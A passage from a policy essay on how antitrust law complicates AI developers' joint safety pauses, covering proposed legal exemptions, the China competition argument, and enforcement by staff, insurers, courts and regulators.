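- If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is little legal risk because there is no agreement.
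- If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the scheme is easier to defend but still works much like a joint restriction.
- If the companies sign a formal agreement with one another, they run the greatest risk.

A firm commitment, verification and penalties for cheating would make a pause more reliable, but they would also help a court find that the companies had made an illegal agreement. Pachocki's proposal, in which each company adopts the limits individually, looks safer legally but gives each company less assurance that the others will comply.

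Companies might argue that safety justifies a pause, but the Supreme Court has rejected a similar defense. An association of engineers had banned competitive bidding, claiming that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The court called this argument an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Judges might be more sympathetic if the risks were catastrophic and fell on outsiders, but a company would have to risk years of litigation to find out. Private plaintiffs can win three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government chooses not to.

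*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests several ways to reduce this uncertainty. Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which protects some joint research but not agreements to restrict output. The amendment could be narrow, allowing only temporary, reviewable restrictions in response to a specific danger. Congress could also copy a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks without violating competition law. This would help developers share warnings, but probably wouldn't help them agree to a pause.

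The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could act sooner by replacing the guidelines on competitor cooperation that they withdrew in December 2024. They have since opened a public inquiry on the subject. A company can also ask the Justice Department for its view of a specific plan. The most secure solution would be a law requiring every developer to stop at certain thresholds, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring.

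Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would let competitors discuss safety. The European Union has no equivalent. It abolished individual exemptions in 2004, and its only safe harbor for standards that competitors set together covers sustainability, according to Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.

There is good reason for antitrust rules to cover agreements to slow down, because the companies that make them may also save money, face less pressure to cut prices, and protect themselves from newcomers. Their support for a pause therefore does not prove that the public would benefit from it. An exemption would be easier to defend if an independent body decided when a pause began and ended, and if companies were still barred from discussing prices or dividing up customers.

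Legal uncertainty explains the lack of a binding joint pause much better than it explains a company's failure to take smaller steps. A developer can slow down alone, publish its safety methods or admit outside evaluators without an agreement. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's publicly released models.

### Developers outside the agreement

An agreement among American companies would leave out their Chinese competitors, which produce the best open-weight models (models anyone can download). David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, argued in September that slowing down would let adversaries catch up. He dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he said, their proposals were a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that benefit the companies they are supposed to restrain.

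Amodei accepts part of the argument about China. He wrote that slowing down by more than the American lead would let projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party pull ahead, but he argues that a smaller slowdown is still worthwhile. If the leading American companies were six months ahead and halved their speed while everyone else continued at full speed, their lead would last a year. They would make six months' worth of progress in that year, which would give them six extra months for safety work. They would then have to speed up again or lose the lead.

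This calculation assumes that the followers' speed does not depend on the leaders. If followers advance partly by copying the leaders' methods and results, they will slow down too, and the lead will last longer. If rivals are closer than the leaders think, the lead will run out sooner.

Cooperation with China could help even if China did not join a complete pause. According to ABC News, Amodei describes several possible agreements. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release, possibly through an international standards body, would be harder to agree on. A speed limit on AI that develops improved versions of itself would be harder still. Amodei argues that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would do little strategic harm to either side. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for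 reporting AI incidents. Amodei supports this but also wants to keep American export controls.

An agreement among the leading companies could not stop a less careful developer from eventually releasing a dangerous capability in an open-weight model, which the developer can't recall once people have downloaded it. The agreement could still give defenders some time by delaying the capability's first appearance. A Chinese open-weight developer can also adopt a precaution without joining an American agreement, as Moonshot did when it decided to filter cyberattack material out of its training data.

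Sacks's two criticisms are in tension. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei says Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the largest developers and give smaller competitors an advantage, and that many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain size. These exemptions weaken the charge of regulatory capture, but they also leave more developers outside the rules. A threshold based on what a model can do would address this better than one based on a company's revenue, since a small company can also release a dangerous model.

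### Who can punish a careless developer now

If a developer stops complying with a safety norm, its rivals can punish it by abandoning their own restraint, as in the repeated game. This hurts that developer only by making the whole industry less safe. The rivals could instead refuse to share research or do business with it, but a joint boycott could violate competition law.

**Staff** can leave, and skilled researchers are hard to replace. The September endorsements came days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, although the timing does not show that his resignation caused them. Jan Leike, who had led alignment work at OpenAI, said when he left in May 2024 that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products." Departures can embarrass a company, but they also remove the people most likely to object in the future.

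**Customers** have a mixed record of punishing developers who don't comply, as the reactions to Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department showed. Few customers can tell which developer skipped an internal test.

Insurers helped INPO because every nuclear operator needed insurance, and insurers charged more for poor performance. With AI, several large insurers have instead asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies, the *Financial Times* reported in November 2025. A company gets no insurance benefit from reducing a risk that its insurer won't cover, unless it can buy cover elsewhere by proving that it is careful.

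**Courts** are more active. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that it had presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). In November, nonprofit groups sued five developers to stop them from building more advanced models (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). Damages could make carelessness expensive, but plaintiffs usually have to show who caused a particular injury. That is easier when a chatbot conversation harms someone than when a skipped test slightly raises the risk of a catastrophe.

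Regulators can impose penalties without waiting for an injury, but the size of the penalties varies enormously. California can seek up to $1 million for each violation of Senate Bill 53, which is less than half an hour's revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year. The European Union can fine the same company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, or $600 million, which is about 11 days' revenue. The larger fine could outweigh the profit from releasing a model a week early, but only if the company thinks it is likely to be caught. Developers have little experience to help them judge that likelihood, because the European Commission's power to enforce these rules is so new.
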